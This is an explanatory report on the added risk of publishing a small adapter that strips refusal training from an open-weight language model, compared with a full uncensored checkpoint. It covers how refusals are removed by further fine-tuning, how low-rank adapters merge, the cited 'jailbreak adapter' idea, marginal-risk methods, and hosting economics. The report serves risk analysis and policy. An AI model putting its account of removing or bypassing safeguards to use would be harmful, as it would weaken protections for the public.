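# The added risk of a detachable safety-stripping module compared with a full uncensored model

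## What a safety-stripping module and a full uncensored checkpoint are

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models and Alibaba with Qwen, so that anyone can download, run and change them. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

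Before release, developers usually train such a model to decline requests they consider harmful, such as a request for help building a bomb. Someone who undoes this refusal training can publish the result in two forms. A full uncensored checkpoint is a complete copy of the model's weights with the refusals already suppressed. A safety-stripping module ("the module") is a small file of extra parameters that suppresses the refusals once a user loads it on top of the base model, meaning the developer's unmodified release with its refusal training intact.

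Complete uncensored models are free and easy to find. The case against the module therefore depends on its marginal risk, the added risk beyond what people could already do without it.

### Refusal training and its removal

Refusal training comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned language, facts and skills from an enormous body of text. The developer adjusts the weights further so that the model refuses certain requests. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR story, the big AI companies employ large numbers of people to show their models when and how to refuse. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

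A chatbot on a company's website usually also has separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs a private copy can trivially switch these filters off. The trained refusals remain, but more training can remove them. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs resemble a set of examples, and anyone with a copy can repeat the process with different examples.

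*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including work by Qi and colleagues, who weakened models' refusals by training them on a handful of adversarial examples. They found that even harmless training data could have some of the same effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious.

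A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and OpenAI returned its users to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Existing copies will keep working whatever OpenAI decides.

Removing refusals gives users access to information about weapons or hacking that the model already contains, most of it from the first stage of training, but adds no new information. It therefore helps to measure compliance and dangerous capability separately. The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A stripped model that answers every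 question about nerve agents with nonsense has a high compliance rate but almost no safety gap on that subject.

### How a low-rank adapter works

The module is an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes a base model's behaviour. People also make adapters for medical vocabulary, a house style or a programming language. Most adapters use a design from 2021 that isn't specific to refusals.

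Much of the work inside a language model consists of multiplying by large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix W takes in a list of numbers x and returns another list, Wx. Ordinary further training alters the entries of W itself, across the whole model, and the result is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave W exactly as it was and to learn a correction beside it. With their correction in place the output h becomes

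h = Wx + BAx

Here W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, but the adapter file is small because it needs to hold only B and A.

Using fewer parameters limits which matrices BA can be, because each row of BA is a mixture of the same r rows of A. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change needed to adapt a trained model is simple enough to satisfy that restriction. In their experiments with GPT-3, a rank of one or two could suffice for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

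For example, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), let B be the column (1, 2), let A be the row (1, −1), and let the input x be (3, 1). The base model alone computes Wx = (6, 3). The adapter computes Ax = 3 − 1 = 2, then multiplies B by 2 to get (2, 4). The sum of the two results is (8, 7).

Combining the matrices before any input arrives gives the same result. BA has the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding it to W gives a matrix with the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1), and that matrix times x is (8, 7).

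### Attached and merged forms of the same change

The two results agree for any matrices of the right shape, because Wx + BAx equals (W + BA)x. Merging adds an adapter's changes to the base weights, which produces a full checkpoint. Hu and colleagues recommend it for models in regular service because the merged model needs no extra multiplication. They also note that subtracting BA restores the original W.

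In exact arithmetic, a module attached to its base model is the same model as the checkpoint made by merging the two. Both would answer the same harmful requests, in the same words if their random sampling matches. Any extra danger from the module must therefore come from how people can store, send, reuse, combine or inspect a small separate file, not from what the model will tell its user.

Not every uncensored checkpoint is equivalent to a base model with a safety-stripping module applied. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of these models and their publishers, describes adapters as only one of several techniques for suppressing refusals. A checkpoint made with another technique may behave differently from the base model with a given module applied.

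In practice, merging can lose small changes through rounding. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format named BF16, in which neighbouring values are roughly 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the weight's size apart. If merging would change a weight by less than half that distance, the weight rounds back to its old value. An attached adapter avoids this particular loss because B and A are stored separately, with finer spacing between values.

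Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits so that a model fits on smaller hardware, which makes the steps between possible weight values coarser. It is the usual way to get a model onto a home computer. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, the weights in a block share a common scale, and each can be only zero or one of seven magnitudes, positive or negative.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of an adapter's update can be lost in merging. They trained an adapter to correct small slips by a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model during long coding tasks, and deliberately kept its update tiny, with a median entry of 1.5 per cent of one rounding step. Merging into 16-bit weights erased 66 per cent of the update, measured by its norm, or overall size, and what survived pointed in a noticeably different direction. Merging the same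 adapter into NVIDIA's low-precision release of the model erased 93 per cent of the update and left the 4-bit weights unchanged. A second adapter, trained in the ordinary way on the same data, lost most of its benchmark gains when merged.

*Scale-QLoRA* (2026) contains a similar finding for NVFP4. Merging changed the weights by only about a hundredth of the size of the adapter's update, leaving the model very nearly identical to the unmodified base. The merged model still kept less than half of the adapter's accuracy gain, but this was more than such a small change would suggest.

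Larger updates survive better. Sandha and colleagues found that the surviving share in 16-bit weights rose from 7 per cent early in training to 38 per cent at the end. Adapters that make big changes can pass through a merge almost intact. In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) used a very large adapter to turn an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into one that fills in many words of its answer at once instead of writing from left to right. Across nine benchmarks, the model averaged 48.7 per cent with the adapter attached and 48.3 per cent after merging. Scores on single benchmarks moved by up to 2.4 points, which is only three answers on a 125-question benchmark. For the image model in *Open Vision Banana* (2026), merging changed scores by no more than 0.2 points on every measure except one.

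Benchmark averages can hide differences in individual answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) checked for such differences after training two smaller models to ignore misleading hints in questions. It compared the attached and merged versions of 51 of the resulting adapters on 3,406 prompts, and the answers agreed on 92.4 to 99.1 per cent of them. The researchers had decided beforehand to trust a merged version only if it agreed on at least 99 per cent and its headline scores barely moved, and three of the 51 passed. Most scores still shifted little, but with one training method merging visibly weakened the new behaviour, probably because rounding wiped out part of a small, widely spread update.

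None of these experiments tested refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about the module. They suggest that merging in 16 bits usually preserves a model's broad behaviour but changes some individual answers, and that a small update merged into a 4-bit model may have almost no effect. Where the attached module and the merged checkpoint behave differently, the module is probably closer to what its maker trained. This advantage is small, because a publisher can test a checkpoint before uploading it and strengthen a change that was lost in the merge. 10a Labs also counted thousands of compressed copies of uncensored models. People probably wouldn't keep making them if compression routinely restored refusals, though the count doesn't measure how the models behave.

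### What a user needs to run each form

A user downloads the full uncensored checkpoint and opens it in a standard program for running models, with no parts to match or assemble. Publishers often offer a quantised version, which runs on consumer hardware.

The module is useless without the matching base model. B and A have to fit the shape of W, and their product is a correction to the particular values W had when the maker trained the module. The user also needs software that loads adapters, in a version that supports that model. Someone who works with open-weight models would not find this difficult, though it takes more than one download.

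The module is a small file, but running it still requires the complete base model, as Hu and colleagues note. Keeping the adapter separate also adds parameters. Kuiper and Bagheri's model had 8.47 billion with the adapter separate and 8.03 billion after merging. The download is small only for someone who already has the base model. Anyone else must download both files, which together are slightly larger than the merged checkpoint at the same precision.

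Because the module and the base model stay separate, the user can detach the module to restore the original model, refusals included. The user can also swap the module for another adapter while the base stays in memory, or load two or more adapters on one base at the same time, which is known as stacking. Since merging is only addition, anyone with the module and its base can merge them into a full uncensored checkpoint and publish that instead.

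### The "jailbreak adapter" of 2024

The worry about a detachable file goes back to *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a short July 2024 paper from Palisade Research, an AI safety research group. Volkov aimed to show that refusal training gives little protection once a model's weights are public. He reported stripping the refusals from Llama 3, then one of the best open-weight models, within minutes and for a few dollars at most. He added that an attacker who had done this once could distribute a "jailbreak adapter" of under 100 MB, which anyone could attach to their own copy of Llama to remove its guardrails instantly.

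That was a remark in the introduction. Volkov measured how well the method removed refusals and whether the model stayed capable. He did not study how such a file would spread, or whether it would do more harm than a complete model with the same behaviour. His paper gives reason to doubt that it would, since it notes that a good uncensored version of the larger Llama 3 model appeared publicly 20 days after the original. The speed he reported adds to that doubt, because it makes remaking (producing a new module or uncensored checkpoint from the base model instead of downloading one) a realistic alternative to finding somebody else's file.

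### Legitimate uses

Some people who want a model without refusals mean no harm. Some users complain that ordinary chatbots turn down innocuous requests. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR in the story carried by WXXI News that such models help catch bad actors and aid cybersecurity research, where a tester may need a model that will act as the attacker. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US research consortium on counterterrorism, said law enforcement may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

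Safety researchers also need stripped models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that worst-case assessments of open-weight models examine the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning, which a tester cannot measure on a model that still refuses harmful requests.

It is hard to tell how much use of uncensored models is harmful, because the models run on private machines and nobody collects data on their use. As a proxy, 10a Labs examined public software projects built around uncensored models. Of the 1,643 it found, it classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75 per cent could have served honest or harmful purposes equally well.

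## How to measure the added risk of one release over another

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert scientific review, describes a broad consensus for judging the risks of openness by marginal risk, which is the risk added beyond that of existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step method based on threat modelling in computer security. They designed it for whole open-weight models, usually with closed models and older technology as the baseline. For example, an open model can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is already on the public internet. A researcher may find a grave risk that disappears once the internet is included in the baseline. The method also allows other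 baselines, so it can compare two ways of publishing the same stripped model.

### The six steps applied to the module

The analysis begins by specifying the threat, including who would misuse the model, for what, by what means and with what resources. For the module, who the actors are matters most, because they differ so much in what they could do without it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts actors into four tiers. Ordinary users don't modify weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other off-the-shelf tools. Skilled developers have a single machine for AI work and the public tools for making adapters. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data,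 money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

The top two tiers have little use for somebody else's module because they can make their own, as can many skilled developers. Ordinary users depend most on other people's work. Tse and colleagues stress that a capable team can strip a model and re-release it for people without that skill to download and run. But a full checkpoint suits ordinary users better than a module because it is simpler to run. The module is therefore mainly useful to a narrow group of people who already run the base model and can load an adapter but can't or won't make one. The group is probably narrower still for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A module removes only the need for fine-tuning.

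The next two steps establish what risks and defences already exist. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A user can also look for a hosted service that runs a stripped model, or try prompts that get around an ordinary model's refusals.

Many existing defences act long after anyone downloads a file. An email filter can catch a phishing message in the same way whether it came from a person, a model with a module attached, or a model with modified weights. The same is true of laws against fraud and the screening that some DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. These defences therefore do not affect the comparison between a module and a checkpoint. Only a defence that acts on the file itself, such as deletion by a hosting platform, can affect one form more than the other. The *International AI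 Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such deletions as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get rehosted or saved copies.

The fourth requirement is evidence that a release adds to the existing risk, and this is often missing. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects from spear-phishing to voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases themselves. In one, on tools that automatically find software flaws, they judged the added risk of open models low. Attackers already had such tools, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. That judgement dates from early 2024 and may no longer hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reports of AI misuse in cyberattacks have become more frequent and more detailed.

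They also found a considerable added risk in their other case, sexual images of real people made without consent. People could already make such pictures with Photoshop, but they can now fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person. Once somebody publishes the tuned model, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop. This example is the closest of theirs to the module because it involves a ready-made modification that unskilled people can use. However, it compares having such a modification with not having one, so it doesn't show whether a small file does more harm than a complete model.

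Developers can collect some evidence before a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. On questions about troubleshooting and practical know-how relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. An equivalent test for the module would apply it to its base model and compare the result with the best uncensored checkpoint of the same base. If that checkpoint is the base with the same module merged in, the scores should be nearly equal.

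The next step is to assess how hard it is to defend against any new risk. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally infeasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a phone or laptop, but feasible and warranted to crack down on versions tailored for abusive imagery. The module is one such version. A platform can delete either the module or a full uncensored checkpoint without touching the base model that other people rely on.

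The last step is to state the assumptions, and the important one for the module is that other ways of removing safeguards will remain easy. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that would take nearly as much effort to remove as fully retraining the model. If they succeeded, few people could remake a module, and a copy of one that worked would be far more valuable than it is now. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have so far found this hard to achieve robustly, so the assumption looks reasonable for today's models.

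Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the method as a complete guide to whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of the release, which for the module would include its use in safety research, and it can't account for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet.

### Three different baselines

Much of the disagreement about marginal risk comes from unstated baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about baselines. A developer can compare a new model with the technology of an earlier year, such as 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. The new model will usually look safer in the second comparison. People who argue about the module can likewise mean any of three comparisons.

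One useful comparison is between the module and an uncensored checkpoint of the same base model. If a good checkpoint is already available, the module can add risk only if a separate file is more convenient or has other uses.

Another case arises when the base model is new and nobody has published a stripped version of it. The module may then give people a more capable model without refusals than any available before. A full uncensored checkpoint published the same day would do the same, so most of this added risk comes from being first rather than from being a module. The lead may also be short. By Volkov's account, it would have been at most 20 days for the larger Llama 3 model.

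The last comparison is with a world that has no uncensored models. Measured this way, the module's added risk includes all the harm that a model without refusals makes possible beyond what people could do with web search and ordinary chatbots. The result may be large, but a hosting platform can't use it to predict what deleting one module would achieve, because the other uncensored models would still be there. It is more useful to a government that wants to know how much risk such models pose altogether.

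Someone who warns that a module lets strangers get help with weapons is probably using the last baseline, while someone who replies that the same module changes nothing is probably using the first, so both could be right.

### The cheapest route to a model without refusals

A simple model makes these comparisons more exact. Suppose a person wants to misuse a model without refusals. Let c be the cost of the cheapest way to get one without the module, counting money, time and effort:

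c = the lowest of the costs of a ready checkpoint, remaking, a hosted service, and prompting around refusals

Let m be the cost of the module route, including the download of the base model if the person doesn't have it. Let w be the highest cost that the person will bear before giving up. The module can matter only if m is below c, since otherwise the person has no reason to choose it. Even then, someone who would have paid c anyway only saves some trouble. The module creates an extra user only when

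m ≤ w < c

The added risk is the number of people who meet this condition multiplied by the average harm each is expected to do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same order to AI risk in general, first estimating the risk without AI from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, then how much AI adds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse an open-weight model and that anyone can download a good uncensored checkpoint of it for free. Of these people, 950 don't have the base model. They would need two downloads to use the module but only one to use the checkpoint, so m is above c and the module makes no difference. The other 50 already have the base model and would save time by downloading only the small module file. If 2 per cent of those 50 would have given up rather than download the whole checkpoint, the module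 adds one user (50 × 0.02) to the 999 who would have gone ahead anyway.

Now suppose that no checkpoint exists. Of the 1,000 people, 700 can and would remake one. The other 300 can't, and have no other way to get an uncensored model. If all 300 would make the effort to use the module, it adds 300 users. A full checkpoint would have served almost all of the same people, so releasing the module instead of a checkpoint still accounts for only about one user.

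The figure of 300 is also correct only if nobody would accept a substitute. If 240 of the 300 would settle for an older uncensored model, the module adds only 60 users. It also gives the other 240 a newer model than they would otherwise have, which increases the harm they can do if the newer model has a larger safety gap. In a world without any uncensored models, those 240 would have no substitute, and all 300 would count as extra users again.

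One extra user among a thousand is a rise of about 0.1 per cent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks. The type of user matters too, since one more person writing scam emails makes little difference but one more who could make a nerve agent might make a great deal. The extra user is more likely to be the scammer, because anyone who gives up when a download is too large probably lacks the persistence to build a weapon.

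The hard part is estimating c. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists conditions that must hold for a second risky model to leave the total risk of misuse unchanged. The brief is about competing AI companies, but the conditions apply here too.

- Bad actors have to know that the first model exists. A checkpoint that someone has never heard of doesn't lower that person's c, so a widely discussed module could reach people who had missed the checkpoint.
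- Switching has to be cheap. Williams and colleagues think it probably is in most cases. Someone who has already built a working system around the base model may still find it easier to attach an adapter than to move to another checkpoint.
- The two models must be no more useful together than apart, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. A module and a checkpoint from the same base probably add little to each other. But people can stack a module with other adapters, and the simple model leaves this out because it assumes that each person picks one route and stops there.

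The model also leaves out what people do with the time they save. If the 49 others who already hold the base spend that time on more fraud attempts, the module adds some harm without adding users.

### Small increments and the total risk

Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the added risks of successive releases can compound into a substantial increase, even if each looks acceptable on its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each release makes uncensored models slightly easier to get and raises the number of people misusing them by 1 per cent. Hardly anyone would think a single release worth stopping, but after 70 releases the number of people misusing these models would have doubled.

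*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open-weight release against earlier ones, as a "slippery slope" and bad risk management. Williams and colleagues, like *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), compare the danger to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. They also fear a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. They found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowers Google DeepMind's score for allowing comparisons with competitors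 to justify its deployment decisions.

The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the point more bluntly. It argues that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that if ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10 per cent.

A commenter on the post worked through an extreme case in which three developers are each 80 per cent likely to build an AI that could kill everyone, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points to an already terrible risk. Uncensored copies of a model can add risk in a similar way, on a much smaller scale. The tenth copy may add almost nothing, but that doesn't make the risk from the first nine acceptable.

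A low marginal risk doesn't settle who is responsible. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who works at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. By the same reasoning, someone who publishes a module may share the blame for what its users do, even if most of them could have used a full uncensored model instead.

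These objections are good reasons not to rely on marginal analysis alone, but periodically reviewing the total risk can address much of the worry about accumulation. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers compare each release with what is already cheap and accessible, and periodically check whether the cumulative trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

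Anonymous publishers of modules are unlikely to volunteer to carry out the review. Hosting platforms are better placed to do it because they can see many of the uploads together. Williams and colleagues think a gradual build-up of risk is especially plausible where no regulator or other body monitors the total.

Compounding is also a bigger problem for successive models than for different files made from the same model. In the invented example, the one person who wouldn't download the checkpoint uses the first module. A second module for the same base would add few such users, unless it were better or easier to find. A stronger base model creates a new group of possible extra users, who may be able to do more harm.

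Tse and colleagues therefore put much of the responsibility on whoever releases the base model. Under their framework, a developer should proceed with a full open-weight release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and uncensored variants of it. The developer would have to account for a safety-stripping module before anyone had made one.

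## What a small file saves in transfer, storage and hosting

People who already have the base model can add the module instead of getting a second full copy. This can save a home user hours of downloading and let a company that runs models use far fewer processors. The saving depends on who has the base model and how many variants they want, and in some cases there is none.

### The size of an adapter

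For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, an adapter of rank r needs r × d_in entries for A and d_out × r for B, so it holds

r(d_in + d_out)

parameters, while the original matrix holds d_in × d_out. Take a matrix with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs. It has about 235 million parameters, and a rank-16 adapter for it has about 590,000, or a quarter of 1 per cent.

Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each with seven matrices that an adapter can change. Four are in the attention part of the layer, which relates words to one another. The other three are in the feed-forward part, which processes each word's numbers separately. The table gives the sum for one layer with a generic rank-16 adapter.

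| Matrices in one layer | Inputs | Outputs | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output (2) | 8,192 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| Attention: key and value (2) | 8,192 | 1,024 | 294,912 |
| Feed-forward: gate and up (2) | 8,192 | 28,672 | 1,179,648 |
| Feed-forward: down (1) | 28,672 | 8,192 | 589,824 |
| Total | | | 2,588,672 |

The module has about 207 million parameters across eighty layers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, its file takes up 0.41 GB. The full model takes up about 141 GB, roughly 340 times as much.

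The file grows in proportion to the rank, so the same adapter at rank 64 would take 1.66 GB. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.05 GB for a rank-64 adapter on this model, which matches an adapter that changes only the feed-forward matrices, with gigabytes counted in powers of two. A rank-16 adapter for the smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, takes 84 MB, consistent with Volkov's figure of under 100 MB for his "jailbreak adapter".

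Adapters are not always so small. Dividing the adapter's parameters by the matrix's gives the adapter's share of the matrix:

r(1/d_in + 1/d_out)

An adapter takes up a larger share of the model's size when the model's matrices are smaller. Many recent models have small matrices because they are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each word through only a few of them. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 128 experts per layer. Chen and colleagues calculate that a rank-64 adapter with parameters for every expert would take 6.18 GB, a tenth of the 60 GB model. Their adapter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama takes less than 1 per cent of the model's size. An adapter without parameters for the experts would be much smaller, but a module for a new model may still not fit in 100 MB.

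### Download times

The next table converts these sizes into download times, assuming the connection runs at full speed throughout. It includes a 4-bit quantised version of the full checkpoint.

| File | Size | 10 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapter | 0.41 GB | 5.5 minutes | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 4-bit full checkpoint | 35 GB | 7.8 hours | 47 minutes | 5 minutes |
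| 16-bit full checkpoint | 141 GB | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |

Someone who already has the base model avoids nearly the whole download. At 100 Mbit/s, the module takes 33 seconds to download and a 16-bit uncensored checkpoint takes just over three hours. If a 4-bit checkpoint would be good enough, the module saves about 46 minutes. Someone without the base model saves nothing, because the module and its base total 141.5 GB, compared with 141.1 GB for the 16-bit checkpoint.

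This difference is unlikely to stop many people who want to misuse a model. A three-hour download runs unattended, so it takes very little effort, and most people with the base model on their own computer have already downloaded a file of the same size. The small file could make a real difference to people who pay for data by the gigabyte, have no disk space for a second copy, or use a base model that an employer or university installed. But the last group might also have to get the file past whoever runs the machine.

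The person who publishes a stripped model also saves time, perhaps more than the users do, since home connections often upload more slowly than they download. At 20 Mbit/s, uploading the full checkpoint would take almost 16 hours, and uploading the module would take less than three minutes. Someone who wanted to publish stripped versions of ten base models might choose modules for that reason.

A separate adapter is quicker to download than a full model, but it makes the model slower to run. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) measured the delay on an 8-billion-parameter model answering one request at a time in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A single rank-64 adapter added 16 per cent to the response time with the base in 16 bits, 26 per cent in 8 bits and 43 per cent in 4 bits. Quantisation speeds up the base model but not the adapter, so the adapter takes a larger share of the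 time. Tran and Yu's software cut the delay to between 9 and 14 per cent on some NVIDIA processors, and the proportion should be lower on larger models. A user can remove the delay by merging the adapter into the base after downloading it, but this uses up the disk space that the small file had saved.

### Storage for many variants

A host that keeps N variants of one base model as full checkpoints needs N times the size of the base. If it keeps them as adapters, it needs

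S_b + N × S_a

where S_b is the size of the base and S_a the size of one adapter, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. For 100 variants of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, full checkpoints take about 14 TB. One base and 100 rank-16 adapters take 0.18 TB.

The saving depends heavily on the number of variants, N. Storing one base model and N adapters takes 1/N + S_a/S_b of the space needed for N full checkpoints, where S_a is the size of an adapter and S_b is the size of the base model. This is 1.3 per cent with 100 variants and about half with two. With one variant it is slightly more than 100 per cent, because the host has to store the adapter as well as the base. Someone who collects many variants therefore saves a great deal of space, but a person who wants to misuse a model usually needs only one that works, and so saves none.

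Storage costs also don't seem to have been a serious obstacle to sharing complete models. In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models whose refusals had been removed with one particular technique, and by May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to WXXI News. The technique edits the weights themselves, so most of these are probably full checkpoints.

### One base model for many customers

Sharing a base matters more when a company runs models for other people. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the graphics processor (GPU) must read the model's weights from its memory. This takes about as long for one request as for thirty, so a server processes many requests in a batch. Chen and colleagues say a GPU needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests at this stage to make full use of its memory.

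Requests for different full checkpoints can't share a batch in this way, because each checkpoint has its own version of the matrix W. Requests for different adapters can. For request number i, with input x_i, the server computes

h_i = W x_i + B_i A_i x_i

The server first computes W x_i, the computationally intensive part, for the whole batch in one operation. It then computes a small correction for each request with that customer's own A and B, and adds it to the result. A request without an adapter gets no correction. Two customers can therefore send the same harmful question in the same batch, and the server may return a refusal to the one using the plain base model and an answer to the one using the module.

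The server can keep unused adapters in the computer's ordinary memory and load one onto the GPU when a request needs it. If the GPU has no room for it, the request has to queue. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when room runs short, using 256 adapters on a mixture-of-experts model running on eight GPUs. The target was for 95 per cent of requests to get their first token within a quarter of a second. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5 per cent of requests waited hundreds of seconds.

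The method works well with enough memory. Tran and Yu ran models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 32 adapters on a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, and generated between 5,300 and 6,300 tokens per second. If 32 customers, one per adapter, were equally active, each would get at least 165 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads. They filled the adapters with random numbers because speed depends on an adapter's shape, not on what it makes the model do, so the module would run as fast as any other adapter of its size.

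Most software for shared serving accepts only the low-rank design. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) reports that vLLM and a rival program, SGLang, refuse to load other kinds of adapter. Walker and Baraniuk adapted vLLM to accept five kinds, some of which store only a few lists of numbers per layer. With up to 1,024 adapters of two very small kinds on one 48 GB GPU, their system handled at least 1.5 times as many requests as it did after the same adapters were converted to the low-rank design. The low-rank design is still the best choice for a publisher who wants a module to work on ordinary servers.

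### Shared and dedicated hardware

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 16-bit checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter Llama needs at least two for its weights alone. Keeping 100 such checkpoints loaded in memory would take at least 200 GPUs. One base model with 100 rank-16 adapters needs 182 GB, which fits on four GPUs and leaves more than 130 GB for requests in progress.

The difference is smaller for small models. Thirty-two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, stored in 8 bits, would take about 256 GB and need four H100s. By Walker and Baraniuk's figure, a rank-64 adapter for a model of this size takes 0.34 GB, so one base model with 32 adapters takes about 19 GB and leaves most of a single H100's memory free.

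These sums count only memory, and they describe models that sit idle most of the time. Sharing saves little when a model has enough customers to keep its own GPUs busy. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines a week of records from a company with more than a thousand adapters in use. On one of the company's base models, five adapters received over 70 per cent of the requests, while the rest each received far less than 1 per cent. The paper suggests that a company can merge such popular adapters into the base and give them their own servers. Giving each of the others its own hardware would be wasteful.

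A popular uncensored model would probably belong with the five, because it would have enough users to fill a dedicated server. Its operator might as well run a full checkpoint, which also answers slightly faster. The module saves the most money when few people want it and the server already runs the same base model for many others.

Customers also slow one another down when their adapters differ in size. When Jaiswal and colleagues ran a rank-8 and a rank-128 adapter together on one server, the slowest responses for the smaller adapter took 84 per cent longer to begin than on a server with only rank-8 requests. By grouping adapters of similar size, they met the same speed targets with as few as half the GPUs that other adapter-serving systems needed. A large company can use this method more easily than someone running an illicit service from a single machine.

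Small operators can share a base model too. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a test in which three adapters, for customer support, technical documents and structured data, share one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on consumer GPUs with 16 GB of memory. Someone could replace one of the three with a safety-stripping module. But a stripped model can also answer harmless questions, so an operator who is willing to let everyone use it can run one full uncensored checkpoint instead. The module is worth using only if the operator wants the ordinary model to keep refusing for other users, or needs the same base for other adapters.

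### What a provider can see

The large savings go to people who run the module on somebody else's server, where the company that owns the server could notice it. Because the company has the uploaded file, it can attach the adapter to the base model, send a set of harmful test requests and compare the compliance rate with that of the base alone. At the speeds Tran and Yu measured, generating short answers to 400 test requests on a small model would take about a minute. The company can also log customers' questions, filter the questions and answers, refuse the adapter or close the account.

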